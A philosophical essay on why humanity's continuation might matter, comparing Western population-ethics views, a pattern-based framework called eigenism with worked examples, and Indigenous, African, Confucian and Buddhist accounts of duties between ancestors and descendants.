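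Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the dangers of technology, made the case in terms of duty. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argues that people who do not yet exist have no right to be born, so our duty to ensure that there are future people cannot be owed to them. He concludes that we owe it to the "idea of Man", which requires that there be human beings to embody it. He also rules out gambling with humanity's existence, however large the possible gain. A collective value that only adds L units cannot produce this absolute ban, because a large enough gain for the ten would always outweigh L.

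Jonas would clearly choose Futures 2 and 3 over Futures 1 and 4. But an idea is general, and human beings who arose separately from us could embody it as well as our descendants could. His value therefore seems to refer to humans as a kind, whereas Wallace's refers to a particular species with a particular past. In the four futures, humans as a kind survive only if that particular species does, because the only humans in them are the ten and their descendants.

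### What makes it the same humanity?

All these views rank Futures 2 and 3 above Future 4 only if the 200 artificial minds are not part of humanity. Philosophers who write about extinction disagree on whether such minds would be. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and he thinks it need not be a catastrophe if we change into another species. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord speaks of humanity as the collection of human beings, but only because no other beings are known to respond to moral reasons. If we give rise to new moral agents, he wants the term to include them. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing.

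She reaches her definition through four cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, so people live on without complex language, art or science. In the third, everyone's life is wretched, for instance under a totalitarian world government. In the fourth, humans have uploaded their minds to machines, or conscious AI has taken our place, and science, culture and enjoyment continue without any human bodies.

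Frick adds a case in which generations of humans follow one another but none knows that any earlier one existed, so each starts from nothing. He says that the species survives but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. The table gives my reading of whether humanity continues in each case if we apply the definitions literally, starting with the dictionary's, which is all living human beings.

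| Case | Dictionary | Bostrom | Ord | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A last few survivors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A virus destroys reason | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Universal misery | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uploads or conscious AI | No | Yes | Yes, if they are moral agents | No |
| Generations that know nothing of each other | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

Bostrom would still call it an existential catastrophe if a small population lived on in misery. He can say this because he treats whether humanity exists and how well it is doing as separate questions. Finneron-Burns deliberately combines them because she wants the definition to reflect what people value about humanity. But if a tyranny made everyone wretched for a century and then fell, her definition would imply that humanity had died out and come back, even though the same families and languages had continued throughout.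 It seems better to say that humanity survived and suffered. Similarly, the last man and woman are humanity near its end, just as a dying person is still that person.

Her argument against counting machines is stronger. She asks anyone who insists on human bodies to explain why they matter, and suggests Williams's answer that it can matter to us who does science and makes music. She therefore thinks intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. Under an impersonal value, the two outcomes would rank very differently, since the machines in her example may live longer and suffer less than we do.

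None of these definitions picks out a lineage. If humans died out and octopuses evolved intelligence ten million years later, Earth-originating intelligent life would exist again, and the octopuses would count as humanity under Bostrom's definition. Flourishing human beings from an unconnected planet would likewise meet Finneron-Burns's definition. Someone who objects to these substitutions wants successors with the right history.

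There are at least two candidates for the right history: biological descent, and a broader inheritance in which each generation brings up the next and passes on its languages, skills and memories. Descent includes Frick's generations that know nothing of each other but leaves out the artificial minds. Inheritance leaves out those generations but could include the minds in Future 4, if the ten raised and taught them. Someone who requires both descent and inheritance would exclude both groups.

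The retired lawyer and philosopher's question of what makes a successor ours also arises in Crocker (2021), who discusses an account of generations as successive cohorts, each linked to the next by time and causation. Crocker would be about as interested in the flourishing of people many centuries from now if none of them were his descendants. He thinks Scheffler may not go far enough in separating the successors who matter from procreation. Adoption supports him on a small scale, since an adopted child can carry on a family as fully as any other. But it doesn't show that just anything could be part of a family, and people who welcome adopted children may still refuse to count machines as family.

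Gradual change makes the line harder to draw. Latin became Italian without any generation noticing that it had changed languages, and humanity could change into something else just as slowly. Wallace sees reason for concern in plans to enhance human nature, because nearly everything we find meaningful depends in some way on our biological limits. For example, a marathon would mean little to runners who never tired. On his account, humanity could lose what we love about it even if each generation descended from the one before.

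### When humanity's good and its members' good conflict

If humanity is something over and above its members, what is good for it may be bad for them. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change. If it threatens our survival, we could make humanity last longer by giving up meat, travel and household appliances, but the people who went without them would be worse off. The sacrifice could in theory be large enough to cause real suffering, and she isn't sure whether any value in humanity could outweigh that.

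In the four futures, the ten have to give up 600 units between them for humanity to continue, so the conflict already exists when L is just above 600. It would be sharper if the descendants' lives were worse, for example if each member of D had −50 units. Frick's condition that humanity should flourish would then remove L, and a person with his view would prefer Future 1. Cholbi likewise thinks that hardly anyone would want future generations to exist regardless of how they lived, and that we would have to weigh their welfare once extinction became a practical problem. The cases in between are harder, because D's lives are drab but worth living and it is unclear whether humanity is flourishing. A collective value needs a rule for these cases, and Frick's term "flourishing" does not provide one.

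The rule must also specify whose loss counts. Supporters of a football club want it to survive, but few would think this enough reason to ruin the players' health. Similarly, someone may value humanity highly as an outcome and still hold that nobody may force people to have children for its sake. L measures how much she wants humanity to continue, but not what she thinks people may do to each other to make that happen.

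### Future people as continuations of a present pattern

A recent proposal tries to remove the gap between our own good and the good of those who continue us. Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, sets out an ethical framework intended for both humans and AI systems, which may be copied or merged. He thinks of identity as a pattern of memories, values and relationships that other beings can carry to a greater or lesser degree. An agent with pattern u then scores an outcome as

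S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is the wellbeing of individual i and c(i), which lies between 0 and 1, is how much of the pattern i carries. An egoist gives herself a c of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone 1. The pattern can also belong to a community, in which case it consists of shared laws, civic memory, trust and local history.

This framework offers a reply to the non-identity problem. Hendrycks treats future people as extensions of the present pattern through time, so a community that depletes its resources has chosen a worse branch of its own pattern, even if it has harmed no particular person. That gives the community a reason to prefer Future 3 to Future 2, but the reason is a kind of self-interest. Many people would say that the bad conditions in a depleted world matter because of what they do to the people who live there, whether or not those people continue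 our pattern.

Much depends on how we measure c. In the version Hendrycks develops most fully, the individuals who carry a piece of the pattern at the same time share the credit for it. If the pattern consists of independent pieces, then

c(i) = (1/T) × Σ s(X)/n(X)

where the sum covers every piece X that i carries, s(X) is the size of the piece, n(X) is the number of individuals who carry it, and T is the total size of the pattern. All the connectedness at any one time therefore adds up to at most 1. Making a community bigger does not by itself raise its score, whereas making it last longer can, because the scores add up over time.

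To apply this to the four futures, we take the ten as the community and suppose that they carry equal shares of the whole pattern. We also suppose that human descendants keep 80% of it and the artificial minds keep 30%. If all the later beings live at once, Future 2 scores 40 + 0.8 × 50 = 80. If they live in ten successive generations of equal size, each keeping 80% of what the previous one carried, the later generations add much more.

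| When the later beings live | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100 | 80 | 88 | 58 |
| In ten successive generations | 100 | 219 | 254 | 120 |

Future 1 comes first in the top row and last in the bottom row, though the number of lives and their welfare are the same in both. So eigenism implies, as Frick holds, that a trillion people spread over a hundred centuries are better than a trillion in one century, and it gives an explicit formula for the difference. It does not favour human successors just because they are human. If the artificial minds also kept 80% of the pattern, Futures 3 and 4 would tie, since their inhabitants have 60 units each.

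The formula also gives less weight to later generations as the pattern fades. If each generation keeps 80% of the previous one's pattern, the tenth keeps about 11% of the original. Hendrycks welcomes this, because it means we need not sacrifice the living for people a million years from now who would be alien to us. Scheffler hopes that the chain of generations will continue indefinitely, and someone who shares that hope may not want later generations to count for less.

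Hendrycks uses the sharing of credit to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Newcomers with nothing distinctive in common with a community carry only generic pieces, such as common knowledge, for which they take part of the credit from the existing members. If M newcomers join N members, and the generic pieces make up a share g of the pattern, the community's score changes by

M/(N + M) × g × (newcomers' wellbeing − members' wellbeing)

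The newcomers can't outweigh a flourishing community, however large M is. But adding them lowers the score whenever they are less well off than the members, even if their lives are very good. Suppose g is one half and the ten members have 100 units each. Adding 100 strangers with 50 units each lowers the score by about 23, while adding one stranger with −10 units lowers it by only 5. Eigenism in this form therefore implies the Sadistic Conclusion, as the average view does.

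It is also uncertain whether the value is tied to our lineage. The formula for c counts the pieces that two individuals share, wherever those pieces came from. Members of a second, unconnected humanity would score just as well as the members of D if they happened to have the same songs, laws and habits. Hendrycks describes the pattern as passing from carrier to carrier through causal chains, so he may mean to exclude such a coincidence. To do so, the statement of the value has to say that the pattern came from us.

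## Ancestors and descendants in Indigenous, African and Confucian thought

Someone who values a way of life because it came from us already values a link of inheritance, which is where several traditions begin. Philosophers who interpret Indigenous, African and Confucian thought describe people as heirs of particular ancestors, with duties to those who will inherit from them. For each account, we can ask what its concern for the future refers to, whether it would matter if different individuals filled the same places, and whether that concern extends to all humanity or only to one's own people.

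People within each of these traditions hold different views. The word "Indigenous" alone covers nearly 400 million people in very different societies. *Indigenous Philosophies on Justice between Generations* (Abe, Fritsch and Wenning 2024) covers Māori, North American and African accounts, and later parts of the same anthology cover Confucian and Daoist ones. The contributors want ideas that could help with climate change, so their chapters are good evidence of what a careful reader can find in a tradition but weak evidence of what most of its members believe.

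### Whakapapa

Whakapapa is a Māori word that literally means "to place in layers". The philosopher Krushil Watene, in *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice*, uses it for a system of relationships that runs back to the origins of the universe and forward as far as anyone can imagine. The relatives in this system include people, animals, plants, rivers, land, and even knowledge and practices. When Māori speakers ask a stranger who she is, the question can translate literally as "who are your waters?" The Blog of the APA's *Kaitiakitanga and Climate Change* (2022) stresses that whakapapa separates past, present and future as well as connecting them. On this account later people are our relatives, whereas Hendrycks's eigenism treats them as simply more of us.

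Concern for the future here refers to descendants and to what they will be related to, such as a particular forest. Watene explains this through kaitiakitanga, usually translated as guardianship. One of its practices is rāhui, a temporary restriction on what people may do in a place. For example, the tribal community Te Kawerau ā Maki restricted access to the Waitākere forest to stop a disease that was killing its kauri trees. New Zealand's Te Urewera Act of 2014 gives another forest legal rights in order to "strengthen and maintain the connection" between it and the Tūhoe people, a purpose that an equally fine forest elsewhere would not serve.

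In Future 2, the ten existing people have 100 descendants with 50 units of welfare each. We can test for this kind of concern with a new variant. Suppose the descendants are the same people with the same welfare, but they have moved away from their ancestors' land and rivers and forgotten them. Someone who cared only about the human line and its welfare would have no complaint, but someone with the outlook Watene describes presumably would, because the descendants have let the old relationships lapse and formed none in their place. The move alone need not trouble her, since Polynesian voyagers carried their knowledge across the Pacific and adapted it to very different islands.

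It would not matter to Watene which individuals the descendants were. In a well-known Pacific saying, people walk forwards into the past and backwards into the future, because they can see the past but not the future. Ancestors have names and stories, whereas descendants are whoever will one day look back at us. Watene thinks this gives descendants a kind of power, because they will decide how to remember us and our hopes for a world we won't live to see depend on them.

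### Seven generations

The Great Law of Peace is the founding law of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of nations in north-eastern North America. People handed it down orally, and several written versions exist. The English version that Arthur C. Parker published in 1916 requires leaders to keep the coming generations in view, including the unborn of the future nation. That passage doesn't say how many generations. It mentions the number seven, but as a measure of how thick a leader's skin should be against criticism. Parker's text can't show how old the seven-generation principle is, because oral teaching may have included things he didn't record.

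Modern versions are more definite about the number of generations and broader about whose future matters. EcoResolution's *Seven Generation Thinking*, written for a general audience, notes that definitions vary but says most explanations require today's decisions to result in a sustainable world seven generations from now. Parker's leaders look after the future of a nation, which makes theirs a collective value about one people, whereas the popular version concerns the whole world and could be held by any person.

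Readings also differ on where to start counting. In *Indigene Klimapolitik und Generationengerechtigkeit*, Matthias Fritsch contrasts the reading that counts seven generations ahead with that of Ted Jojola, an urban planner from the Pueblo of Isleta in New Mexico. Jojola regards the present generation as a bridge between at least three generations of ancestors and three of descendants. At 25 years to a generation, the first reading extends 175 years ahead and Jojola's extends 75. If the 100 descendants in Future 2 lived in ten successive generations of ten, the first reading would cover 70 of them and Jojola's would cover 30.

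Taken literally, either reading excludes the harm from waste that starts leaking into a river after 250 years, because the victims would live beyond the horizon. Later generations would count those victims when they applied the rule themselves, but by then the waste would already be in the ground. Fritsch's "at least" suggests a better interpretation, in which the number is a minimum that stops people from thinking only of their own children.

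### Returning a gift to someone else

Fritsch builds a general theory from such accounts, drawing especially on two Potawatomi scholars, Kyle Whyte and Robin Wall Kimmerer. Whyte asks what we owe for our ancestors' gifts and how we can become good ancestors ourselves. Philip Blake, a Dene elder from northern Canada, gave one answer when he said that his people's greatest wish was to pass on the land in the condition they received it.

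Fritsch calls this relationship asymmetrical reciprocity. In ordinary reciprocity, B repays A for a gift, but here B passes the gift on to C. The relationship is also asymmetrical because the gift helped to make B who she is. She didn't exist before it and then decide whether to accept her native language or the land that feeds her. Finally, B can never make the gift wholly her own, because there is always more to a language or a river than one generation can take from it.

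Fritsch (2020), in *Responses to Critics of Taking Turns with the Earth*, explains how this differs from the familiar idea that people deserve benefits in return for what they contribute. That idea implies that we owe future people nothing, because they have contributed nothing to us. Fritsch instead derives each person's obligations from what that person has received. Whether those who benefit next have contributed anything is secondary.

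The philosopher Janna Thompson raises the case of greedy predecessors who leave wealth behind only because they cannot keep it when they die. Their heirs seem to owe nobody anything. Fritsch concedes that such people may create no direct debt. But their wealth also depended on workers, institutions, tilled fields and selected seeds, and he thinks other people handed some of these down on purpose. This is a fair answer for most fortunes, though it makes the debt much vaguer, because no heir could list her creditors or say how much each gave.

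Some inheritances are damaged. Fritsch imagines someone who wears out a bicycle delivering newspapers, then hands on both the bicycle and the profits. The next user should spend some of the profits on repairs before passing the bicycle to a third person. Fritsch argues that people in rich countries who have inherited the gains of industry and colonisation should likewise repair the damage that came with them. He recognises that "gift" is an odd word for the results of conquest. Whyte calls the privileges that many settlers created for their descendants "gifts of a troubling sort".

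### Debts to ancestors in African thought

Workineh Kelbessa finds a similar pattern in many African worldviews. The living have a duty to respect their ancestors, which obliges them to keep the environment healthy for later generations. They reward their ancestors indirectly, by doing for their successors what the ancestors did for them. Kelbessa's account also covers future generations of animals and the well-being of the Earth. Kevin Behrens has also written about duties to future generations in African thought, and about justice between species as well as between generations.

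An everyday debt works the same way. Suppose a friend lends you money and dies before you can repay her, so you pay her children. If she had had different children, you would have paid them instead. But you couldn't repay the debt by paying the children of a stranger who had lent you nothing. On Kelbessa's account, different successors could likewise take the place of the actual ones without any loss, but different ancestors could not.

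Joseph Agbakoba, who works from the Igbo tradition of Nigeria, is less concerned with debts. He thinks relations between generations should follow a principle of dynamic harmony, or homeostasis, the biological term for how a body keeps its temperature steady as the weather changes. The living, the living-dead (the ancestors) and the yet-to-be-born have different roles that should complement one another and adjust to new circumstances. A generation that used up what the others need would upset the balance. It seems that Future 1 would too, because it leaves the place of the yet-to-be-born empty. But this principle does not determine how many people should fill that place, or whether a larger generation would be better than a small one.

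A role can also represent more than the individual who fills it. Watene cites Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò's observation that Yoruba speakers address an older person with the plural pronoun they use for a group. Táíwò suggests that to speak to an elder is to speak to history. The elder is still a particular person with her own likes and dislikes, but the pronoun expresses a respect due to anyone of her age.

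How far these duties extend depends on how we describe the ancestors. If they are the forebears of one village, we seem to owe the duties to that village's later generations. The southern African idea of ubuntu, as Watene reports it, is broader because it ties a person's humanity to living in relation to human and non-human communities. Kelbessa's concern for the Earth also extends beyond any one people, though it is still based on what particular ancestors did.

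### Confucian families and distant descendants

Yat-hung Leung and Mario Wenning read Confucius as treating the spirits of the dead as neither fully existent nor non-existent. People who sincerely take part in a ritual behave as if (*ru*) their ancestors were present, which expresses their gratitude and respect. Leung and Wenning recommend the same attitude towards future people. For example, a village council might leave a chair empty at its meetings for the villagers of 2126 and ask what they would say.

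An advantage of the proposal is that nobody needs to know who those villagers will be. A man who makes an offering to his grandfather can remember which dishes the old man liked, whereas the council has to imagine the person in its chair from general knowledge of what people need. The ritual makes absent people vivid, but it cannot turn a future villager into a particular person.

Marion Hourdequin draws on the early Confucian idea that relationships make a person who she is. She contrasts this with theories that treat generations as rivals with competing rights. She argues that people who are grateful for the care they have received will want to care for others in turn, and so will belong to a community that extends into the past and future. They can then share a commitment to a flourishing community instead of trading present well-being against future well-being.

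In the four futures, though, each of the ten has 100 units if nobody follows them and 40 if somebody does. Hourdequin could reply that the ten would not see this as a sacrifice, because the community's flourishing is part of their own good. That reply works if the community's continuation is worth at least 60 units to each of them. If it is worth 50, each still loses 10, however deeply relationships have shaped them. A good upbringing may remove the conflict between generations, but the relational idea of a person doesn't guarantee that it will.

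Jing Iris Hu argues that we could be moved to care about people far from us in time because people in the past, present and future share certain emotions and moral sensibilities. Mencius thought these belong to basic human psychology, while Xunzi, another early Confucian, thought we acquire them through training. In Mencius's best-known example, anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, whoever the child was. This is the strand of Confucian thought that extends most easily to all humanity. But the onlooker is responding to a child in plain view, and we can't see a child of the year 2200. Hu's approach therefore needs a good deal of the training Xunzi described, even if Mencius was right about human psychology.

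James Miller doubts that Confucian ethics can motivate responsibility for the distant future. He thinks it mainly asks descendants to take care of their ancestors, including remote ones, and he turns to Daoist ideas about transience to supply what it lacks. One could reply that ancestors need descendants to honour them, and the *Mencius* calls having no descendants the worst way to fail one's parents. But that would make descendants valuable only as a means, much as penicillin was valuable only for the sister's life. If a family would be content to die out provided a temple promised to perform its rites for ever, Miller is right about that family's values.

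Hiroshi Abe argues that responsibility for the future and responsibility to the dead presuppose each other. He draws on Hans Jonas, who held that there must continue to be human beings, and on the Japanese philosopher Tetsuro Watsuji. The first responsibility is to foresee and prevent harm, and the second is what Abe calls "letting-the-dead-be". Our ancestors can remain present in the future only if later people exist to whom they are present, so anyone responsible to the dead must also take responsibility for the existence of later generations. Responsibility for the future in turn includes an obligation to the past, because human beings form a historical whole, and this makes us answerable to our ancestors' authority.

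The first half of the argument is convincing for anyone who accepts a duty to the dead, since the dead can be remembered only if someone is alive to remember them. The second half is harder to accept. Engineers who build a sea wall for the people of 2200 seem to take full responsibility for them without considering the dead. Some ancestors also wanted terrible things, such as the permanent enslavement of other people, and their heirs do better to go against those wishes. Abe's historical whole does extend beyond a duty to one's own family. It looks much like the humanity that Wallace says we love, a species with a particular past.

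### One's own people or every people

We can't use the example of the ten to distinguish concern for one's own people from concern for humanity, because the ten are all the humans there are. Suppose instead that twenty people are alive, ten in each of two peoples, and that all twenty fare equally well whatever happens. In one future, each people has 100 descendants with 50 units each. In the other, the second people dies out and the first has 200 descendants with 55 each. No descendant has ancestors in both peoples.

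| Whose welfare counts | Both peoples continue | Only the first continues |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants of the first people | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| Descendants of the second people | 5,000 | 0 |
| All later human beings | 10,000 | 11,000 |

A member of the second people who cares about her own line prefers the first column, but someone who adds up the welfare of humanity's later members prefers the second, even though a whole people disappears in it. So someone who holds a collective value about humanity can be as indifferent to the loss of a people as someone who holds an impersonal value is to the loss of humanity.

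Some of these philosophers would choose the first column because a set of relationships ends when a people does, rather than out of loyalty to one side or concern for the total. Watene takes up an image from the Pacific writer Epeli Hau'ofa, who described the region as a "sea of islands" instead of "islands in a sea". His phrase draws attention to the water that connects the islands, which he hoped would also be a route to the rest of the world. Whakapapa begins with a particular people and place but has no outer boundary. Someone who thinks this way has reason to regret the end of either people, including one she does not belong to.

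Fritsch is more suspicious of talk about humanity as a whole. He thinks our responsibility is to the most vulnerable generations, not to humanity and its survival. He argues that people who have benefited from colonisation can picture catastrophe as lying ahead, while many Indigenous peoples have already lost their land, their ties to its plants and animals, and control over their own affairs. Speaking of a single human future hides this difference. This is a strong point against careless uses of "we", but it doesn't show that humanity's survival is unimportant, since the most vulnerable generations would die in an extinction too.

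Thinkers also disagree about who may adopt these values. Blake offered his people's way of life as a system of values that others might live by, and said, "This we are willing to share." Fritsch reports that Kimmerer encourages everyone to become indigenous to a place and to see themselves as heirs to Indigenous teachings, whereas Whyte, Chris Caldwell and Marie Schaefer deny that the teachings apply to humanity as a whole. (Their essay's title, which describes the lessons as "Not Just for 'All Humanity'", is milder.) Fritsch, who describes himself as a white settler, worries that outsiders who have taken the land will now take the ideas too. He thinks they can legitimately inherit the teachings only if they also resist continuing colonialism and support the return of stolen land.

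### Is a relation a further kind of object?

The debts that Kelbessa and Fritsch describe are person-indexed in one direction only. Ancestors are particular people, and no choice of ours can change who they were. Successors are whoever comes to stand in the right relation to them. If *a* is the fixed party, such as an ancestor or a community, and R is the relation, the simplest value with this structure is

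V = Σ w(x), over every x who stands in relation R to *a*

where w(x) is the welfare of x. If *a* is a lineage and R is membership of it, this is just the collective function that adds up the welfare of the lineage's members. Relations used in this way pick out who counts, and they add no new kind of object.

Watene and Hourdequin seem to want something more. They care how well the relationships themselves are going, which we can write as

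V = Σ q(a, x)

where q(a, x) measures the quality of the relationship between *a* and x. Two descendants can have equal welfare and different values of q, for instance if only one of them knows the songs and looks after the river. The table sets this value beside one that requires only biological descent. In every case the newcomers or descendants have 50 units each.

| Change to Future 2 | Descent matters | Relationships matter |
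|---|---|---|
| Other descendants, who keep the relationships equally well, replace D | No objection | No objection |
| Unrelated humans who know nothing of the ten replace D | Objection | Objection |
| D grow up knowing nothing of the ten or their land | No objection | Objection |
| Unrelated children, whom the ten adopt and teach, replace D | Objection | Perhaps no objection |

The last cell depends on the tradition and on the person. Someone who thinks genealogy is part of the relationship may welcome adopted children and still mind if every line of descent ended. It is similarly unclear whether the 200 artificial minds in Future 4 would be descendants if they learned the songs and honoured the ten, because none of these philosophers addresses that question in their accounts of ancestors.

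Land raises a different difficulty for the classification. A value about the forest Te Urewera is not impersonal, because it refers to a particular thing. It is also not person-indexed or collective in the usual sense, because a forest is neither a person nor a group of people. We could broaden "person" to include the forest, as Watene's use of "relatives" perhaps suggests, or treat values about places as a further kind. Either way, the choice between actual people and general goods leaves out places, which many people want to last.

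### How far this avoids the non-identity problem

Fritsch (2010), in *Asymmetrical reciprocity in intergenerational justice*, notes that duties derived directly from the claims of future people run into the problems Parfit raised. Fritsch instead derives them indirectly, from what each generation received from its ancestors. If the community in Parfit's depletion case received good land on the understanding that it would pass the land on, then depleting it breaches a duty no matter who is born later, and we need not identify a victim in the twenty-fourth century. The main advantage Fritsch claims for his approach, though, is that it joins responsibility for past pollution to duties towards the future.

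This answer requires duties owed either to nobody or to the dead. Fritsch accepts the second, and holds that whenever we give to the future we also discharge a debt to the past. This is straightforward for someone who believes that her ancestors are still members of the community. But if she thinks that the dead no longer exist, explaining how depletion could be bad for them is as hard as explaining how it could be bad for people who would not exist without it. Leung and Wenning's "as if" may help her to act well, but acting as if someone had a claim does not mean that they have one.

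The indirect approach works better for past wrongs, which raise the same problem. Colonisation changed who met and had children, so most people now alive in colonised countries would never have been born without it. A person-affecting argument could then imply that colonisation left none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Fritsch's bicycle argument doesn't need that comparison, because it depends on who received the profits and who received the damage. Both questions have answers even if everyone concerned owes their existence to the conquest. A people that continues through time can also have lost its land before any of its present members was born.

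The results are more limited for choices about the future. Blake's standard, to pass on what we received in the same condition, sets a minimum. Suppose that the ten inherited a world that can support lives of 50 units each. In Future 2, they pass on an equal world and so fully meet their debt, which gives them no reason to prefer Future 3, where later people have 60. If they had inherited a world that could support lives of 60 units, they would fall short in Future 2. How the same two futures compare would therefore depend on what happened before either began, which is reasonable for a debt but surprising for a view about which future is better.

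Fritsch accepts that his theory needs additions. Besides asking what condition the gift was in when we received it, he would ask what it would take for the gift to work well for its next users, and this does favour Future 3. Thompson asks what part ancestors still play once the interests of future people supply the reasons. Fritsch replies that past and future are too closely connected for us to separate them as sources of reasons. Even so, the extra 10 units matter here because they are good for the next users, whoever they are. The midwife who plans for the babies of 2040 has the same concern, which also leaves open how many people there should be.

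## Humanity's future in Buddhist, Daoist, Christian and Islamic thought

A midwife planning for the babies of 2040 does not know who they will be. If she believes in rebirth, she may think that they already exist, some as elderly patients in the same hospital and others as animals. Whom she can care about therefore depends partly on what she thinks separates one being from another. Many Christians and Muslims expect human history to end, so its length can hardly be what they ultimately care about.

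### Rebirth and the list of those who count

Perrett's *Rebirth* compares two views of a person's existence. Jews, Christians and Muslims generally believe that each of us is born once, dies once and then lives on forever. In the Indian tradition, each of us has already lived earlier lives, with no first one. Buddhists hold that an ordinary being is reborn after death, perhaps as a human, an animal, a god or an inhabitant of a hell.

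If beings are reborn, the non-identity problem does not arise. In Parfit's depletion case, the beings born after the depletion already existed and would have been born somewhere anyway. A woman born into the depleted world can therefore complain that she might have had a better life under conservation. In *Future generations and the metaphysics of the self* (2003), Perrett concludes that belief in rebirth rules the problem out, but that our obligations to future generations still need a justification.

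Rebirth implies that a person-indexed value covering every being alive now can also cover the people of the far future without adding anyone to its list, because they are already on it. The list has to include animals, gods and hell-beings, since any of them may later be reborn as a human.

Suppose that 200 non-human beings exist alongside the ten people in the four futures, and that we follow all 210 through one more life. Those not reborn as descendants or artificial minds are reborn elsewhere, with e units of welfare each. This assumes that a being can be reborn as a machine. If we add the ten people's present lives as before, Future 1 scores 1,000 + 210e, Future 2 scores 5,400 + 110e, Future 3 scores 6,400 + 110e and Future 4 scores 12,400 + 10e.

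| Welfare of a birth elsewhere | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1,100 | 4,300 | 5,300 | 12,300 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,400 | 6,400 | 12,400 |
| 70 | 15,700 | 13,100 | 14,100 | 13,100 |

When e is zero, the scores are the same as those of the total view, although the value refers to a fixed list of individuals. Future 1 ranks first if e is above 57, because everyone then goes somewhere better when humanity ends.

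Ancestry is irrelevant to this value. In the *Aggañña Sutta*, an early discourse about origins, most beings move to a radiant heavenly realm when the world contracts, and come down again when a new world forms. The humans of the new world are not biologically descended from those of the old one. Unlike someone who cared about the human bloodline, someone who cared about the beings themselves would not regard the new humans as strangers.

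Karma, the process by which deeds bring good or bad results to whoever did them, complicates the inference. On one account, even your distaste at a pile of rubbish results from something you did wrong, perhaps in an earlier life. If past deeds fully determined a being's welfare, depletion could change where she was born but not how well she fared, and her complaint would fail. Another early discourse, the *Sīvaka Sutta*, lists causes of pain besides karma, including changes in the weather. A Buddhist who accepts that list can think a ruined climate harms people who did nothing to deserve it.

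### Does the doctrine of no-self undo this?

Buddhists deny that anyone has an enduring self. In their view, a person is a collection of physical and mental events, which they sort into five groups: body, feeling, recognition, mental formations and consciousness. A name such as "Nāgasena", which belongs to a monk in a famous dialogue, refers to such a collection much as "chariot" refers to a collection of parts such as wheels and an axle. Persons therefore exist by convention, and it is unclear whether that convention can treat someone before and after a death as the same person.

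Harris (2018), in *Promising Across Lives to Save Non-Existent Beings*, discusses the bodhisattva, someone who vows to become a Buddha in order to free all beings from suffering. The eighth-century monk Śāntideva expressed this aspiration as a wish to live for as long as space endures and dispel the world's miseries. But the next life brings a new body and, for nearly everyone, no memory of the last one. This raises the question of whether the bodhisattva is making a vow, which binds only the person who takes it, or a promise on behalf of someone else, as when a father promises that his son will do something after the father's death.

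A causal connection between two lives is not enough to make them the lives of one person. An oak that grows out of a grave does not continue the person buried there, even if the body feeds the tree. Karma isn't enough either. If Bill steals from Ted and the bad result somehow befalls Sam, that doesn't make Sam the same person as Bill. Buddhists also can't appeal only to the usefulness of identifying with a future life, since people often care as much for their children as for themselves without mistaking their children for themselves.

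Harris finds a better basis in habits of feeling and response. Buddhists believe that a quick temper, a liking for sour tastes or an ability to concentrate can pass into the next life when memories do not. He compares this to a woman who permanently loses her memory and settles among strangers, but keeps her temperament. It seems to him more a matter of choice than of fact whether she is still the same person. This view fits the traditional formula that the one who takes rebirth is neither the same as the one who died nor another. It also allows Jay Garfield's alternative, in which the bodhisattva's lives belong to different people who pass on a commitment like runners in a relay.

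Early Buddhist stories favour the stronger reading. Farrington points out that the people in them are distinct and persistent, and that each bears the results of her own acts. Still, if Harris is right, someone who holds a value about existing beings doesn't have to extend it to their rebirths. If she does, the value reaches the far future. If she instead treats later beings as heirs, a value about the ten people still scores Future 2 at 400.

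The link also weakens over many lives. A bodhisattva sets out to replace anger with patience, so after a thousand lives little may remain of the temperament he began with. An unbroken chain of lives would still connect the first to the last, but neighbouring lives would resemble each other far more than the first and last do. The value covers distant beings only if its holder cares about the chain as well as the resemblance.

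Śāntideva gives a more radical reason for not relying on identity. He observes that the one who dies is not the one who is born, yet we try to spare our future selves pain. If we do this for someone who is not strictly us, we have as much reason to do it for others. Pain has no owner, and we should prevent it because it is pain. This concern is for suffering in any sentient being, so the value is impersonal. The belief in rebirth lets a value about existing beings reach the future, but the doctrine of no-self weakens the motive for having a value about particular beings at all. Śāntideva's argument needs the premise that suffering is bad whoever has it. Without it, someone could conclude that she has no reason to worry about her own future either.

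### What a Buddhist would lose if humanity ended

In *Buddhism and effective altruism*, Baker argues that efforts to safeguard humanity's long-term future are futile on the classical Indian Buddhist view, because beings who have not awakened will be reborn in a cycle that contains more suffering than well-being. The same reasoning counts against welcoming extinction as the end of suffering. If every human died painlessly tonight, nobody would leave the cycle, because only awakening frees a being from it.

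An essay in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle describes the end of existence as relatively good from the viewpoint of Theravada, the main Buddhist school of Sri Lanka and much of mainland South-East Asia. But it adds that craving non-existence is an obstacle to awakening, and that human life is precious because it offers a chance to awaken. On this view, humanity matters greatly, but as a means to awakening. The essay also mentions compassion for the beings who would suffer as they died out, which would be a reason to prevent a painful extinction even if the species' survival did not matter for its own sake.

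Perhaps a Buddhist should therefore fear the loss of the teaching more than any other loss. In the thirteenth century, Korean Buddhists carved their scriptures onto more than 80,000 wooden blocks, many of which would be useless without readers. Human extinction would mean the loss of the teaching if no other beings nearby could learn and practise it, though the loss would be smaller if humans in another world could.

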